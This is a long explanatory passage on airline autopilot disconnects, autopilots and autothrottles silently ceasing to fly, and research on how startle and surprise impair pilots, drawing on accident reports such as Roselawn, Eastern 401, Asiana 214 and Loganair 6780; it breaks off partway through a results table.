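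As the aircraft began descending to 8,000 feet, its speed rose past the limit for the extended flaps. An alarm sounded, and the crew retracted the flaps. The autopilot, which was holding a fixed rate of descent, raised the nose to make up for the lost lift. At 3:57:33 p.m. the measured angle of attack passed 5 degrees and the ailerons began to move. The autopilot's monitor cut power to its aileron motor because the ailerons were moving faster than the monitor's limit of 3.6 degrees per second. Within a quarter of a second the ailerons were almost at their stops. The aircraft rolled right to 77 degrees, and no stall warning sounded because the angle of attack was too low to trigger one.

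The pilots first lowered the nose and turned the wheel left, and the aircraft began to roll upright. When they pulled the nose up, the angle of attack passed 5 degrees again and the ailerons snapped back to the right. The aircraft rolled one and a quarter times in nine seconds, while one pilot or the other pulled back for most of that time. When they relaxed the pull, the ailerons responded again, but by then the aircraft was at 6,000 feet and diving steeply. The pilots levelled the wings, but as they pulled out of the dive at 375 knots, the outer wings broke off close to the ground. About 24 seconds had passed since the disconnect.

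A pilot would have needed about 60 pounds of force on the wheel to hold the wings level at the start. The NTSB noted that this force was within the regulations, but thought that its sudden onset, without warning or training, had most likely prevented a timely recovery.

It is harder to say how much the autopilot had hidden. The recorded increases in drag were small, and simulations showed only a slight tendency to roll right just before the upset. The best evidence that hand flying would have helped comes from an ATR 42 that rolled four times near Newark in 1993. The autopilot disconnected at the first roll, and the crew, then flying by hand, noticed before the fourth that the controls had become "spongy". ATR said in a 1992 brochure that pilots would feel abnormal rolls better when flying manually. At Roselawn, though, retracting the flaps took the wing past its critical angle in a few seconds,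 which left little time to feel a change in the controls.

The French investigators, the BEA, disputed the NTSB's view of the crew. In findings on the FAA's website, the BEA (2022) argued that company policy required the pilots to leave the icing, that their failure to do so led directly to the accident, and that they had received warnings about autopilot disconnects and rolls. The NTSB answered that the manufacturer had given vague information about "roll axis anomalies" without telling pilots how to recognise freezing rain, or that the autopilot might disconnect and the ailerons move by themselves. The NTSB's argument is stronger on what the crew could have known, but they would have avoided the accident even without that knowledge if they had asked to leave the ice.

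### Two horizons over Sweden

West Air Sweden 294 was cruising at 33,000 feet on the night of 8 January 2016, carrying mail from Oslo to Tromsø. There was no moon, cloud or turbulence. The captain was flying while briefing the co-pilot on the approach, so both may have been looking partly at charts. SHK's *Accident in Oajevágge, Norrbotten County, Sweden on 8 January 2016* (2016), the Swedish investigation report, describes the flight second by second from the first false reading.

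One of the aircraft's two inertial units began to indicate, falsely, that the nose was rising at about 6 degrees per second. The captain's attitude display used that unit, and after two seconds he exclaimed "What". A second later the autopilot disconnected, probably because its two pitch commands no longer matched, and an 18-second alarm began. The elevators moved nose-down at about the same time.

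The display warned of this fault with a yellow "PIT" symbol, which flashed when the two pilots' pitch readings differed by more than 4 degrees. But when the indicated pitch passed 30 degrees, the symbol was removed along with everything else classed as clutter, and red arrows appeared as a cue to push the nose down. The symbol had flashed at most four times by then, although it stayed on in the simulator where the crew had trained.

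The captain pushed hard enough to lift both men against their straps. The co-pilot's display was still correct. Thirteen seconds in, with the nose actually 20 degrees below the horizon, that display too dropped its warning and showed red arrows, which pointed up. The co-pilot said "Come up", then called for turns in different directions. The captain asked for help. Neither mentioned the standby horizon between them, which SHK assumed was working. After 17 seconds the aircraft exceeded its maximum operating speed, and by 23 seconds SHK thought there was little chance of recovery. The aircraft hit the ground upside down 80 seconds after the first false reading.

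Unlike the ATR at Roselawn, this aircraft was level and in trim when the autopilot disconnected, so its pilots didn't need to do anything. A simulation matched the recorded dive using only the movements of the elevator and stabiliser. The disconnect was defensible because the commands conflicted, but the pilots had no way to learn which data had gone bad. The airline also had no procedure or standard call for an automatic disconnect, so neither pilot announced that he was flying or compared his display with the other's.

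On AirAsia 8501, an attempt to clear a minor fault disconnected the autopilot. Indonesian investigators traced repeated warnings to a cracked solder joint in the unit that limits rudder travel. After the fourth warning, somebody apparently pulled circuit breakers for the two computers that supervised the unit. This disconnected the autopilot and autothrust, removed the stall protection and left the rudder slightly deflected. The A320 rolled left for nine seconds before either pilot touched a sidestick. The co-pilot then pulled back, and the aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and crashed, killing all 162 people on board.

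### Where investigators found startle

SHK concluded that the West Air captain had experienced a "surprise effect", and gave this more weight than possible fatigue. It did not claim a startle reflex. The captain exclaimed before the alarm sounded, so the alarm probably did not cause the reaction.

For Colgan Air 3407, US investigators did name startle. They inferred it from the captain's control movements, judging his pull inconsistent with his training and consistent with startle and confusion.

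In the NTSB's probable cause for Roselawn, "sudden and unexpected" describes the aileron reversal, not the pilots' reaction. The voice recorder picked up expletives and heavy, irregular breathing, which could have come from startle or from struggling with a violently rolling aircraft. The official cause of the China Airlines 006 accident concerns the captain's attention before the upset, so startle explains little. During the nine seconds without a sidestick input on AirAsia 8501, the pilots may have been surprised or simply looking elsewhere. There is no usable voice recording from Air Algérie 5017, so any account of what its crew felt is a guess.

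### What a list of crashes cannot show

These seven accidents were chosen because the autopilot disconnected, so they show how a handback can go wrong but not how often it does. Estimating that would require the number of disconnects that ended harmlessly, and no public count appears to exist. Investigators seldom examine a flight in which the crew hears the alarm, takes the controls and re-engages the autopilot a minute later. The FAA described autopilots in service as safe, while citing several serious incidents and accidents over ten years in which an autopilot had disconnected with the aircraft out of trim or at an unusual attitude.

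Partial counts exist for some aircraft. After Roselawn, the NTSB found 24 earlier reports of roll-control trouble, all on the ATR 42, the smaller sister of the ATR 72. Thirteen involved icing, and five of those happened in conditions consistent with freezing drizzle or rain. One aircraft banked to 80 degrees over Wisconsin in 1988 and another to 40 degrees over the Indian Ocean in 1991. All five crews recovered. Including Roselawn, one of the six known cases ended in a crash, but the true crash rate was probably much lower, because flights that rolled only mildly would have gone unreported.

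In the Swedish case, the aircraft's manufacturer expected fewer than 5.7 undetected failures per million flight hours from inertial units of that type, and airlines had about 9,100 such systems installed. If each flew 2,000 hours a year, the upper limit would be about 100 undetected failures a year. Yet SHK and the unit's maker searched for an earlier malfunction like this one and found none. Either failures were much rarer than that limit, or nearly all were milder and crews handled them.

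The list also can't show what would have happened if the autopilot had stayed on. Autopilots tend to disconnect in ice, storms and system faults, when an aircraft is already more likely to crash. At Roselawn, the air was moving the ailerons faster than the autopilot could, so the autopilot could not hold them. On Air Algérie 5017, the autopilot stayed on into the stall, which was worse than disconnecting.

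The NTSB found that the ATR crews who recovered from earlier rolls had usually seen a large, gradual loss of speed beforehand. They had not extended their flaps, so a small increase in speed was enough to bring the ailerons back under control. The Roselawn crew had no such warning, needed a much larger change of speed and trim, and could not extend the flaps again because the system blocked them above 180 knots. Quick reactions may have helped the earlier crews, but their aircraft were also easier to recover.

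Harmless outcomes can also mislead. The aircraft in the 1988 incident recovered, and ATR told airlines that the autopilot was "normally disconnected by its monitoring system" and concluded that "nothing needs to be changed". In 1989 the FAA banned autopilot use in icing on the ATR 42. It lifted the ban in 1992, once the aircraft had vortex generators, small fins that smooth the airflow ahead of the ailerons.

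## How can automation stop flying without the crew noticing?

On Air France 447, a loud alarm sounded when the autopilot disconnected. Automation can also stop doing part or all of its task without an alarm, while the crew believes the automation is still flying the aircraft. This is called silent withdrawal, and it can happen without an equipment fault. In most of the cases below, the pilots either triggered the change without knowing it or relied on a function that was not available.

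Minor mix-ups of this kind are common. Chen (2025), in *Quantifying Startle and Surprise*, cites a survey in which 200 airline pilots reported an average of three "automation surprises" each per year. Of the 180 recorded cases, 90% caused no undesired aircraft state and 1% led to damage. Pilots discovered 89% of the cases themselves, often only after the flight had been affected. The survey could not include changes that nobody noticed.

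### A push on the control column

Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, a Lockheed L-1011, was approaching Miami on the night of 29 December 1972 when the light confirming that the nose wheel was down did not come on. The crew climbed to 2,000 feet, engaged the autopilot and began working on the light. The wheel was down, but both bulbs in the light had burned out.

The L-1011's autopilot could hold an altitude, or it could work in a more basic mode, control wheel steering, in which it kept the aircraft steady and the pilot changed its attitude by pressing on the column. According to the FAA's *Lockheed Model L-1011*, 15 pounds of force on the column was enough to switch the pitch axis to the basic mode. The engagement lever did not move, and the only signs of the change were that a light above the instrument panel went out and "ALT" disappeared from two displays.

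The flight recorder shows a slight downward jolt 288 seconds before the crash, just as the captain told the flight engineer to go below and look at the wheel. Investigators suspected that the captain had leaned on the control column as he turned to speak, but they could not confirm it. When the aircraft was 250 feet below its selected height, a half-second chime sounded and nobody reacted. A flashing amber light should have accompanied the chime, but Eastern's aircraft suppressed it below 2,500 feet. There was no moon, and there were few lights on the ground. A controller's radar showed the aircraft at 900 feet, but he knew the radar sometimes gave false readings and asked only how things were "comin' along". The first officer said, "We did something to the altitude," seconds before the aircraft hit the Everglades. Of the 176 people on board, 101 died.

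The two pilots may not have had the same information. The captain's autopilot computer changed mode at 15 pounds and the first officer's at 20, so a push of between 15 and 20 pounds could have removed "ALT" from only one pilot's display. The NTSB thought that the first officer's computer was flying the aircraft, in which case he could have seen the change. Its *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc* (1973) blamed the crew's failure to monitor the instruments during the last four minutes. That is fair, since the altimeters were working, but the crew were relying on a system that could stop holding height with almost no visible sign.

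The Boeing 737 kept a similar design for decades. The British AAIB's *Report on the serious incident to Saab 2000, G-LGNO* (2016) notes that 737 crews did not always recognise the change to control wheel steering. Since January 2015, a firm push on the column of a new 737 has instead disconnected the autopilot, which sets off the alarm.

### One axis disconnects

An autopilot can also stop controlling one axis while still controlling the others. On 23 March 1994, the captain of Aeroflot 593, an Airbus A310 flying from Moscow to Hong Kong, let his children sit in his seat. His teenage son held the control wheel against the autopilot for about half a minute, and the autopilot stopped controlling the ailerons but continued to control pitch.

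A small light came on, but no alarm sounded. The pilots had trained on Soviet-built aircraft that gave an audible warning, and they did not notice the light. The aircraft banked slowly at first, and the boy was the first to point out that it was turning. The autopilot was still controlling height, so it raised the nose as the bank steepened, until the aircraft was close to a stall and the autopilot disconnected completely. The crew never regained lasting control, and all 75 people on board died. A complete disconnect at the start would have been easier to notice, and the aircraft would still have been nearly level when the pilots took over.

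### The autothrottle at San Francisco

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines 214, a Boeing 777, hit a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco in clear weather. Three passengers died. The pilot flying was an experienced captain with 33.5 hours on the 777, and the pilot monitoring was on his first flight as an instructor. The autothrottle was on but was not controlling speed during the last part of the approach.

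The cause was an interaction between the autopilot and the autothrottle. The 777 can hold its speed either by adjusting thrust or by raising and lowering the nose. In flight level change mode, the autopilot controls speed with the nose, and the autothrottle sets the thrust for a climb or descent. The autothrottle may then go into HOLD, in which it leaves the thrust levers where they are. This is harmless as long as the autopilot is controlling the speed. The aircraft had been in this state earlier in the approach, descending through 6,300 feet at a steady 210 knots.

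Lacagnina (2014), in *Mismanaged Descent*, traces what happened next, and the table follows that sequence.

| Position | What the pilot flying did | What the automation did |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 feet, 12 nautical miles out | Selected a fixed rate of descent and the autothrottle's speed mode | Autopilot held the descent rate, autothrottle held the speed |
| About 5 miles out, 450 feet too high | Set 3,000 feet, the height for an abandoned approach, and 150 knots | Went on descending |
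| Shortly afterwards | Selected flight level change, expecting a faster descent | Began to climb towards 3,000 feet, raising the nose and adding thrust |
| Immediately afterwards | Disconnected the autopilot, pulled the thrust levers to idle and pushed the nose down | Autothrottle changed to HOLD |
| 1,300 feet | Set a target speed of 137 knots | Nothing, as no system was controlling speed |

The word HOLD appeared on the strip of the display that lists the active modes, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed it. Lacagnina quotes the NTSB as calling this "not surprising", because research shows that pilots often miss changes on this strip, especially unexpected ones. The pilot flying had not announced that he was selecting flight level change, and his colleague was probably busy with the flaps. The pilot flying also believed that the autothrottle was "always working" and would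 protect the speed even after he had moved the levers by hand. Other Asiana pilots and instructors had similar misunderstandings.

The instructor nearly fixed the problem by accident. Asiana pilots had an informal habit of switching off both flight directors for a visual approach and then switching one back on. According to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the autothrottle would have returned to speed mode and held 137 knots if both switches had been off at the same moment, but they never were.

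At 500 feet the speed was 137 knots, but it was still falling. The engines were at 24% of full fan speed, when they should have been at about 56%. A low-speed warning came at 120 knots. The instructor pushed the levers forward at 114 knots, and the stick shaker activated at 39 feet. Judging from the heights and distances, the autothrottle had probably been in HOLD for one to two minutes.

Asiana accepted that the crew had failed to monitor the speed, but argued that the autothrottle logic had disabled the aircraft's minimum-speed protection (AIN, 2014). KQED reported that American and European regulators had already warned Boeing about this behaviour. The NTSB put the crew's handling of the descent first, and listed the system's complexity and Boeing's inadequate description of it as contributing factors. The crew could see the airspeed, which supports the NTSB's ranking. But a pilot who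 misunderstands what HOLD means gains little from reading it, so better monitoring of the mode display alone might not have prevented the crash.

### A go-around switch that did nothing

Three years later, another 777 crew relied on an autothrottle that did not respond. On 3 August 2016, Emirates 521 was landing at Dubai when it floated a long way down the runway, and the commander decided to go around (abandon the landing and climb away). He pressed the go-around switch, which normally makes the autothrottle advance the thrust levers.

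The 777 disables this switch on the ground. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the wheels had been on the runway for six seconds without the pilots realising it, so pressing the switch did not change the thrust. The aircraft still had enough speed to rise to 85 feet before sinking. AeroInside quotes the official finding that the thrust levers stayed at idle until the last three seconds before impact. Everyone on board escaped, but a firefighter died.

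The main signs available to the crew were that the levers did not move forward and the engines did not speed up. Boeing's procedure required the pilots to check that thrust was increasing, but they did not. AirlineRatings' *Emirates crash report suggests engine power came too late* shows that the manual mentioned the disabled switch and told pilots who go around after touchdown to continue with the normal procedure. But the switch works in the go-arounds that crews usually practise. Arabian Business' *Investigation reveals cause of 2016 Emirates plane crash in Dubai* quotes the investigators in the United Arab Emirates, who cited reliance on automation and a lack of training in go-arounds from close to the runway.

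This gap lasted only seconds, compared with nearly five minutes on Eastern 401, but the aircraft was close to the runway with its engines at idle, so the crew had no more than a few seconds to spare.

### An autopilot that never engaged

On Kenya Airways 507, the autopilot had not been engaged, so there was no handback of control. The Boeing 737 took off from Douala, Cameroon, shortly after midnight on 5 May 2007, into a dark, stormy sky. The captain called for the autopilot and let go of the controls. Either nobody pressed the button or the autopilot did not accept the command. The co-pilot did not confirm that it had engaged, and the displays did not show it as engaged.

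For about 55 seconds nobody was flying the aircraft. It tended to roll slightly right, and the bank grew too slowly for the pilots to feel. A "bank angle" warning sounded at around 35 degrees. The captain then took the controls and made confused inputs that steepened the bank, and the aircraft spiralled into a swamp, killing all 114 people on board. A disconnect alarm could not have helped, because the autopilot had never engaged. The crew needed to check for an indication that it had engaged before letting go of the controls.

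### Fighting an autopilot that is still on

Pilots can also make the opposite error and believe that the autopilot has disconnected when it is still flying. On 15 December 2014, lightning struck Loganair 6780, a Saab 2000 turboprop with 33 people on board, at 2,000 feet near Sumburgh in Shetland. The commander took the controls and pulled back. He had flown 4,640 hours on the older Saab 340 but only 143 on this type, and a simulator exercise on the 340 had taught him that a lightning strike could disable the generators and therefore the autopilot.

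The autopilot was still engaged, and still had orders to hold 2,000 feet. The AAIB describes three features of the Saab 2000 that combined badly:

- Pulling on the column moved the elevator but did not disconnect the autopilot.
- The autopilot could trim in the opposite direction to the pilot's pull.
- The trim switches on the control wheel, which a pilot would naturally press to relieve a heavy load, did nothing while the autopilot was on.

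The harder the pilots pulled, the further the autopilot trimmed nose-down. By 4,000 feet they were pulling with more than 80 pounds of force and had the column almost fully back. At high speed the trim had more power over the elevator than the column did, so the nose still dropped. The aircraft dived at up to 9,500 feet per minute and exceeded its speed limit by 80 knots.

A fault in an air-data computer, lasting perhaps a tenth of a second, ended the struggle by disconnecting the autopilot 2 minutes and 46 seconds after the lightning strike. The pilots' trim switches began to work, and the aircraft levelled out about 1,100 feet above the sea. Without the fault, the autopilot would have stayed on until the nose was 17 degrees down.

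The crew had indications of what the autopilot was doing. The letters "AP" were green on their displays, though if the autopilot had been off they would still have been there, in white. A flashing "P" and "R" showed that the autopilot was out of trim in pitch and roll, and amber captions, a caution light and chimes followed. The commander did not know what the "P" meant, and the manual did not explain that it could mean a pilot was overriding the autopilot. Both pilots later remembered hearing the disconnect alarm when the lightning struck, but the flight data show that the autopilot did not disconnect then. They seem to have remembered the alarm because they expected it.

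Other crews had also worked against an autopilot that was still engaged. An Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya in 1994, killing 264 people, after the co-pilot pushed the column forward while the autopilot trimmed nose-up for a go-around. On a Fokker 100 near Paris in 2000, the crew moved passengers to the front of the cabin to help lower the nose, unaware that the autopilot was raising it. In 2008 the autopilot indicator lights in a small Cessna jet lost power, and the commander probably took the dark lights to mean that the autopilot was off. He found the controls stiff, landed at 193 knots and stopped 50 metres from the end of the runway.

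### Surprise without a startling stimulus

Surprise, unlike startle, does not need a sudden stimulus. Three letters disappearing from a panel cannot startle anyone, and their disappearance causes no surprise if nobody is looking. The pilot is wrong about the aircraft from the moment the automation stops, but is surprised only when something contradicts the belief that all is well.

By the time the crew notices, the aircraft is usually doing something very different from what they expect. On Eastern 401, the captain asked, "Hey, what's happening here?" about three seconds before the aircraft first hit the ground. He had heard no alarm loud enough to startle him, and he had no time to work out what was wrong. A pilot who hears a disconnect alarm at least knows that the autopilot has disconnected, and roughly when. If the automation stops flying silently, the pilot has to discover that it has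 stopped, work out how long ago, and deal with whatever the aircraft has done since.

The wrong belief also affects how the pilot interprets new evidence. On Asiana 214, the instructor said "It's low" when both the height and the speed were too low. The pilot flying, who thought the autothrottle was controlling the speed, apparently took this to mean the height and pulled the nose up, which slowed the aircraft further. Loganair 6780 began with a flash and a bang that could well have startled the crew. But the startle would have faded within seconds, and Chen attributes much of what followed to the commander's outdated understanding of how the aircraft reacts to lightning, which stress made harder to revise.

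Pilots who discover late that the automation has stopped flying may still be startled, for example by a stall or bank warning, and by then their understanding of what the aircraft is doing is already out of date.

### Should every change set off an alert?

The obvious remedy is to make every change conspicuous. After Eastern 401, the NTSB recommended that the amber altitude light flash at all heights, including below 2,500 feet. The change was cheap and hard to argue with because it restored a warning the crew always needed.

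It is harder to design an alarm for mode changes, because most of them are normal. Asiana 214 went through at least five changes of autopilot or autothrottle mode in its last few minutes, and the pilot flying had asked for most of them. The autothrottle entered HOLD twice on the way down, once harmlessly. An alarm for every HOLD would sound on routine descents, and crews would learn to ignore it. A useful alarm would have to detect the dangerous combination of the autopilot off, the thrust levers at idle and the speed falling.

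Pilots can fail to hear even a clear alarm. The AAIB cites a simulator experiment by Dehais and colleagues, who told 28 pilots which failures to expect and demonstrated the warnings beforehand. All the pilots then faced a landing gear failure. Half also faced windshear, a sudden change of wind that made the landing much harder. In that group, 57% failed to detect the gear warning, while every pilot in the other half heard it. The sample is small, but these pilots were better prepared than a real crew would be.

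Investigators have therefore recommended more than extra indications. For the 777, the NTSB called for a simpler autoflight design, better training and a low-energy alert that accounts for height, speed and engine response time. The existing alert was designed for cruise and came too late for a landing aircraft with its engines at idle. Because the proposed alert would respond to low energy regardless of the autoflight mode, it would also catch failures that nobody foresaw. However, it would sound only once the aircraft was already in some trouble.

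After Loganair 6780, the AAIB recommended that a firm pull or push on the controls should always disconnect the autopilot, and that automatic trim should never oppose the pilot. With that design, the autopilot on this flight would have disconnected about 20 seconds after the lightning strike, in a gentle climb. Among the 22 airliner types the AAIB surveyed, only the Saab 2000 still combined all three troublesome features.

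Saab replied that an autopilot's main purpose was "not to disconnect", and that letting the trim switches turn it off would cause more accidental disconnects. It also argued that such a disoriented crew might have done worse without the autopilot. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority, SHK, stressed that the aircraft had behaved as designed. Accidental disconnects are a real drawback, but most other manufacturers had accepted them, and the AAIB knew of no serious incident resulting from autopilots that disconnect when a pilot overpowers them.

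The regulators accepted only part of the argument. The AAIB's *SAAB 2000, G-LGNO* records their replies. The European regulator, EASA, issued a directive for the Saab 2000 in 2018. In 2021 it revised its guidance to discourage trim that opposes the pilot, but still let manufacturers deal with the hazard through "an appropriate alert and flight crew procedure". The AAIB rated this "Not Adequate" because the Loganair crew had both an alert and a checklist and used neither. In June 2024 the FAA said it had adopted the AAIB's recommendation in its final guidance, which it expected to publish that September.

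## What do startle and surprise do to a pilot?

An autopilot disconnect can startle and surprise a pilot at once, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which reaction caused a mistake. Researchers have tried to separate the two in laboratories and flight simulators, for example with thunder during a forecast storm, which should startle a pilot without causing much surprise. Their results show more clearly how long startle lasts than which reaction does more harm.

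### The reflex and the stress response

The startle reflex is a chain of involuntary muscle contractions that begins with a blink and runs down the body to the legs. *Managing Startle and Surprise in the Cockpit* (Landman, 2019) puts the first measurable signs at 10 to 20 milliseconds after the stimulus. *Performance Recovery Following Startle* (Thackray, 1988), a review for the FAA, gives a duration of 0.3 seconds for a mild reflex and up to 1.5 seconds for an intense one. The reflex matters to a pilot whose hands are on the controls because it moves the arms and fingers. The shoulders rise, the elbows bend and the fingers curl, typically within 100 milliseconds (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026, *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*).

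The startled person then looks at whatever caused the reflex. The arousal fades if the cause is harmless, but stress persists and may grow if it looks like a threat. The amygdala, a part of the brain that processes emotion, signals the hypothalamus, which triggers the release of adrenaline and noradrenaline, and later of cortisol. The heart and breathing speed up, the pupils widen and the palms sweat.

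Stress also affects attention, which is normally guided by a pilot's goals but tends to shift to whatever is most conspicuous or threatening. Pilots then find it harder to stick to a plan or ignore an irrelevant alarm.

*Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals* (2025) lists sweatier skin, wider pupils and a slower heartbeat as signs of surprise, whereas startle makes the heart beat faster. People startle more when they are already afraid and less when they hear the same noise repeatedly, which complicates the design of experiments.

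### How long a loud noise disrupts people

Thackray wanted to estimate how quickly a pilot could respond to sudden turbulence or the failure of an automatic control system. In a 1965 experiment, he told volunteers to respond to any sound by moving a control stick to the left and flipping a button on top of it. The first sound was an unexpected 120-decibel burst of noise, and they took 0.89 seconds on average to respond. They averaged 0.37 seconds for the 50 quiet tones that followed and 0.42 seconds for a second loud burst at the end. They took more than twice as long to respond to the first burst as to the quiet tones, but lack of practice may explain some of the difference, since the first burst was also the first trial.

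When another researcher, Sternbach, used a pistol shot as the signal to press a button, people took between 0.13 and 3.3 seconds to respond. Heart rates rose more in the slowest people than in the fastest, and some described a gap in their thinking. One told him, "I thought I pressed it at first, then I realized I hadn't."

Thackray and Touchstone (1969), in *Recovery of motor performance following startle*, tested whether the disruption outlasts the reflex. Because a single button press cannot show this, thirty people learned a tracking task that required continuous corrections by hand. Two minutes into a 30-minute session, they heard a 115-decibel noise. Their tracking was worst in the first two or three seconds and was still significantly impaired after ten. The most affected third almost doubled their error, while the least affected third hardly changed. People who did badly after the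 first noise tended to do badly again after a second one in the middle of the session.

Thinking takes longer to recover from a startle than hand movements do. Thackray cites one researcher who found that a startling noise impaired mental subtraction during the next 30 seconds, and another who found that people were worse at matching symbols for 17 to 31 seconds after being startled.

Later authors have exaggerated these numbers. Landman credits Thackray with showing that pilots' tracking suffered for at least 30 seconds, but Thackray's review gives about ten seconds for tracking and 30 for arithmetic. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context* puts the impairment of information processing at 30 to 60 seconds, citing the same experiments among others. The measurements in Thackray's review support about half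 a minute of impairment at most after one loud noise with nothing else going wrong.

### How a mistaken understanding survives

A pilot who has recovered from the noise still has to work out what is happening. *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) combines earlier theories of perception, surprise and stress into a model of this process. Its central idea is the frame, a structure of knowledge built from experience that links separate observations into a situation the pilot recognises. A frame for cruising on autopilot would include what the instruments should show, what usually happens next and what the pilot should do. Expert chess players use similar structures to memorise a position very quickly, if it makes sense in terms of the game.

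In the model, the pilot goes round a loop:

1. The pilot perceives something. The active frame steers attention towards what ought to matter, so evidence that does not fit is easier to miss.
2. The pilot appraises it. This can be fast and automatic, or slow and effortful. If a fast appraisal suggests a threat, the pilot startles.
3. If the evidence conflicts with the frame strongly enough, the pilot is surprised. A faint or inconspicuous conflict may not reach that threshold.
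4. The pilot tries to explain the conflict, which takes slow, deliberate thought. The options are to dismiss the evidence as a misreading, to add detail to the frame, or to replace it.
5. Replacing the frame is called reframing. When it works, puzzling evidence falls into place and the right response becomes obvious. When it fails, the pilot may adopt another wrong frame, or have none and react to one thing at a time.
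6. The pilot acts, and the result provides new evidence.

People avoid replacing a frame if they can, perhaps to save effort. Landman illustrates this with the 2004 crash of Flash Airlines 604. The captain had begun a long climbing left turn, and the aircraft then rolled into a right bank too slowly for him to feel it. When the first officer told him they were turning right, he asked, "How turning right?" He had noticed the conflict, but he then rolled the aircraft further right and lost control. In Landman's interpretation, he was still reading the artificial horizon as if the aircraft were banked left. Some parties to the investigation did not rule out other causes.

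Pilots can also return to an old frame. In 2013, a Boeing 737 approaching Brisbane climbed unexpectedly because the crew had selected the wrong autopilot mode earlier in the flight. They noticed this and disconnected the autopilot. Later the aircraft banked left because its rudder was slightly deflected, and they blamed the autopilot again. They took 80 seconds to realise that it was not engaged.

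Stress mainly impairs the slow steps. It reduces working memory and makes it harder to switch between complex tasks. Stressed people also struggle to see how pieces of information relate to each other, which they must do to form a new frame. They prefer familiar, simple solutions, even when the evidence counts against those solutions. A startled pilot might therefore respond quickly to an alarm but be unable to work out what caused it.

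This last part of the model has the weakest support. Landman calls the interference with reframing hypothetical, and much of the evidence for it comes from general research on anxiety and attention. An accident can illustrate the process but cannot test it, because nobody can observe the pilot's frame.

### Surprising pilots on purpose

An unexpected signal has little effect when the response is simple. Thackray describes an experiment in which secretaries pressed a button near their typewriters whenever a buzzer sounded. When it sounded without warning once or twice a week, they took about 0.8 seconds to respond in the first month, a third longer than when they were ready for it. The effect is larger for a pilot, who usually has to recognise a problem before choosing a response.

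In 2013, Casner, Geven and Williams compared pilots' responses to expected and unexpected abnormal events. According to Landman's summary, pilots took longer to respond to the unexpected events, and had more trouble recognising an unexpected wind shear and responding to it correctly. The researchers did not report whether they had checked that the pilots were surprised.

Martin and colleagues focused on startle in an experiment published in 2016. Their pilots flew the same missed approach twice, once with an unexpected fire alarm and the sound of an explosion. The pilots were going to abandon the landing with or without the noise, but a third of them began the manoeuvre late when they heard it. Startle can therefore delay a decision the pilot already knows how to make, though the experiment does not show how it affects a pilot who has to diagnose a problem.

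Schroeder and colleagues misled pilots about what was coming, then used a sudden tailwind to stall the aircraft during final approach. In the recovery, 78% of the pilots made errors, although they had practised it many times. The study had no comparison group, so nobody could tell how many would have made the same errors in a stall they expected.

*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) added the missing comparison by giving twenty airline pilots the same stall twice, once expected and once as a surprise. The pilots practised stall recoveries in a moving simulator before the test, and half of them had the surprise stall first. In both stalls, a tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds while the simulator trimmed the nose up without alerting the pilot.

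Before the expected stall, the researchers told the pilots it would come at a particular landmark. Before the surprise stall, they said the next part of the session would deal with illusions of motion, and asked the pilots to climb at the landmark and pay attention to how the climb felt. About five seconds before the landmark, they asked the pilots to rate their sickness on a scale beside the throttles, and the stall began while the pilots were looking down at the scale.

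| Step in the recovery | Pilots who met it in the expected stall (of 20) | Pilots who met it in the surprise stall (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the autothrottle at least two seconds before large control inputs | 11 | 6 |
| Push the nose down before making strong roll or rudder inputs | 16 | 6 |
| Respond promptly to the stick shaker and avoid setting it off again | 10 | 5 |
| Use the trim to help lower the nose | 9 | 3 |

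When surprised, 14 of the 20 pilots met fewer of the criteria and none met more. One pilot said afterwards that he had a different "mental image" of the task and "had to switch", which fairly describes reframing. The average time to the first response rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds.

All of the pilots, however, recovered without approaching a critical safety limit, and the average height loss rose only from about 1,500 to 1,700 feet. Many had also missed steps in the stall they expected, so their practice had not made them fully proficient. Landman and colleagues could not rule out that thorough training would have protected them from the effect of surprise.

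The distraction also complicates the result, because a pilot looking at a sickness scale will respond late whatever frame is active. The extra two seconds therefore reflect both the distraction and the wrong frame. The distraction probably matters less for the order of the pilots' actions once they began to respond. The biggest drop was in pushing the nose down first, which is also the most important step in a stall.

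On a scale from 0 to 10, the pilots' surprise ratings rose from 1.4 in the expected stall to 8.4 in the unexpected one. Their startle ratings also rose, from 1.2 to 4.3, so the experiment did not isolate surprise. But their anxiety ratings did not differ significantly, and their heart rates rose by about 14 beats per minute in both stalls. This fits the part of the model in which a mismatch itself harms performance, but does not support the part in which stress blocks reframing, because the surprise did not measurably add to the stress.

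Two further experiments in Landman's thesis come closer to isolating the effect of a wrong expectation. The participants, who were not pilots, formed a false belief about which way the aircraft was banked, in one experiment while flying a simulator and in the other from misleading sensations during a real flight with their eyes closed. They then had to level the wings using the artificial horizon. When the horizon contradicted their belief, some rolled the wrong way, as the Flash Airlines captain did. They responded too quickly for the error to come from being overwhelmed, and some took considerable time to correct it.

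Landman's project began in 2015 under the title "Inducing startle response in flight crew". By the end, its focus had moved from startle to surprise, because pilots' confusion appeared to come mainly from the mismatch between what they expected and what happened.

### Does startle or surprise do more harm?

Chen and colleagues tried to measure startle and surprise separately. Their 26 professional pilots had between 280 and 25,500 hours of experience. Each flew a simulated light twin-engined aircraft alone around a landing circuit at Schiphol eight times, with a different scenario each time.

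While flying, the pilots heard a number from 0 to 9 every 2.5 seconds. They had to click the autopilot disconnect button once if the number was odd and twice if it was even. The researchers told them always to put flying the aircraft first. Pilots with less spare mental capacity are expected to respond more slowly to a secondary task like this. The researchers averaged each pilot's reaction times over the ten numbers that followed each event, then subtracted the pilot's reaction time when sitting on the runway.

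After each flight, the pilots rated the event on two scales from 1 to 5. The startle scale had six statements, including "It made me physically flinch" and "It shocked me". The surprise scale had five, such as "I did not see it coming". Chen developed both scales for a doctoral thesis because nobody had validated the single questions used in earlier experiments. The startle scale includes a statement about stress or frustration, so it measures more than the startle reflex.

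| Scenario | Did the pilot have to counter an upset? | Average startle | Average surprise | Extra reaction time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
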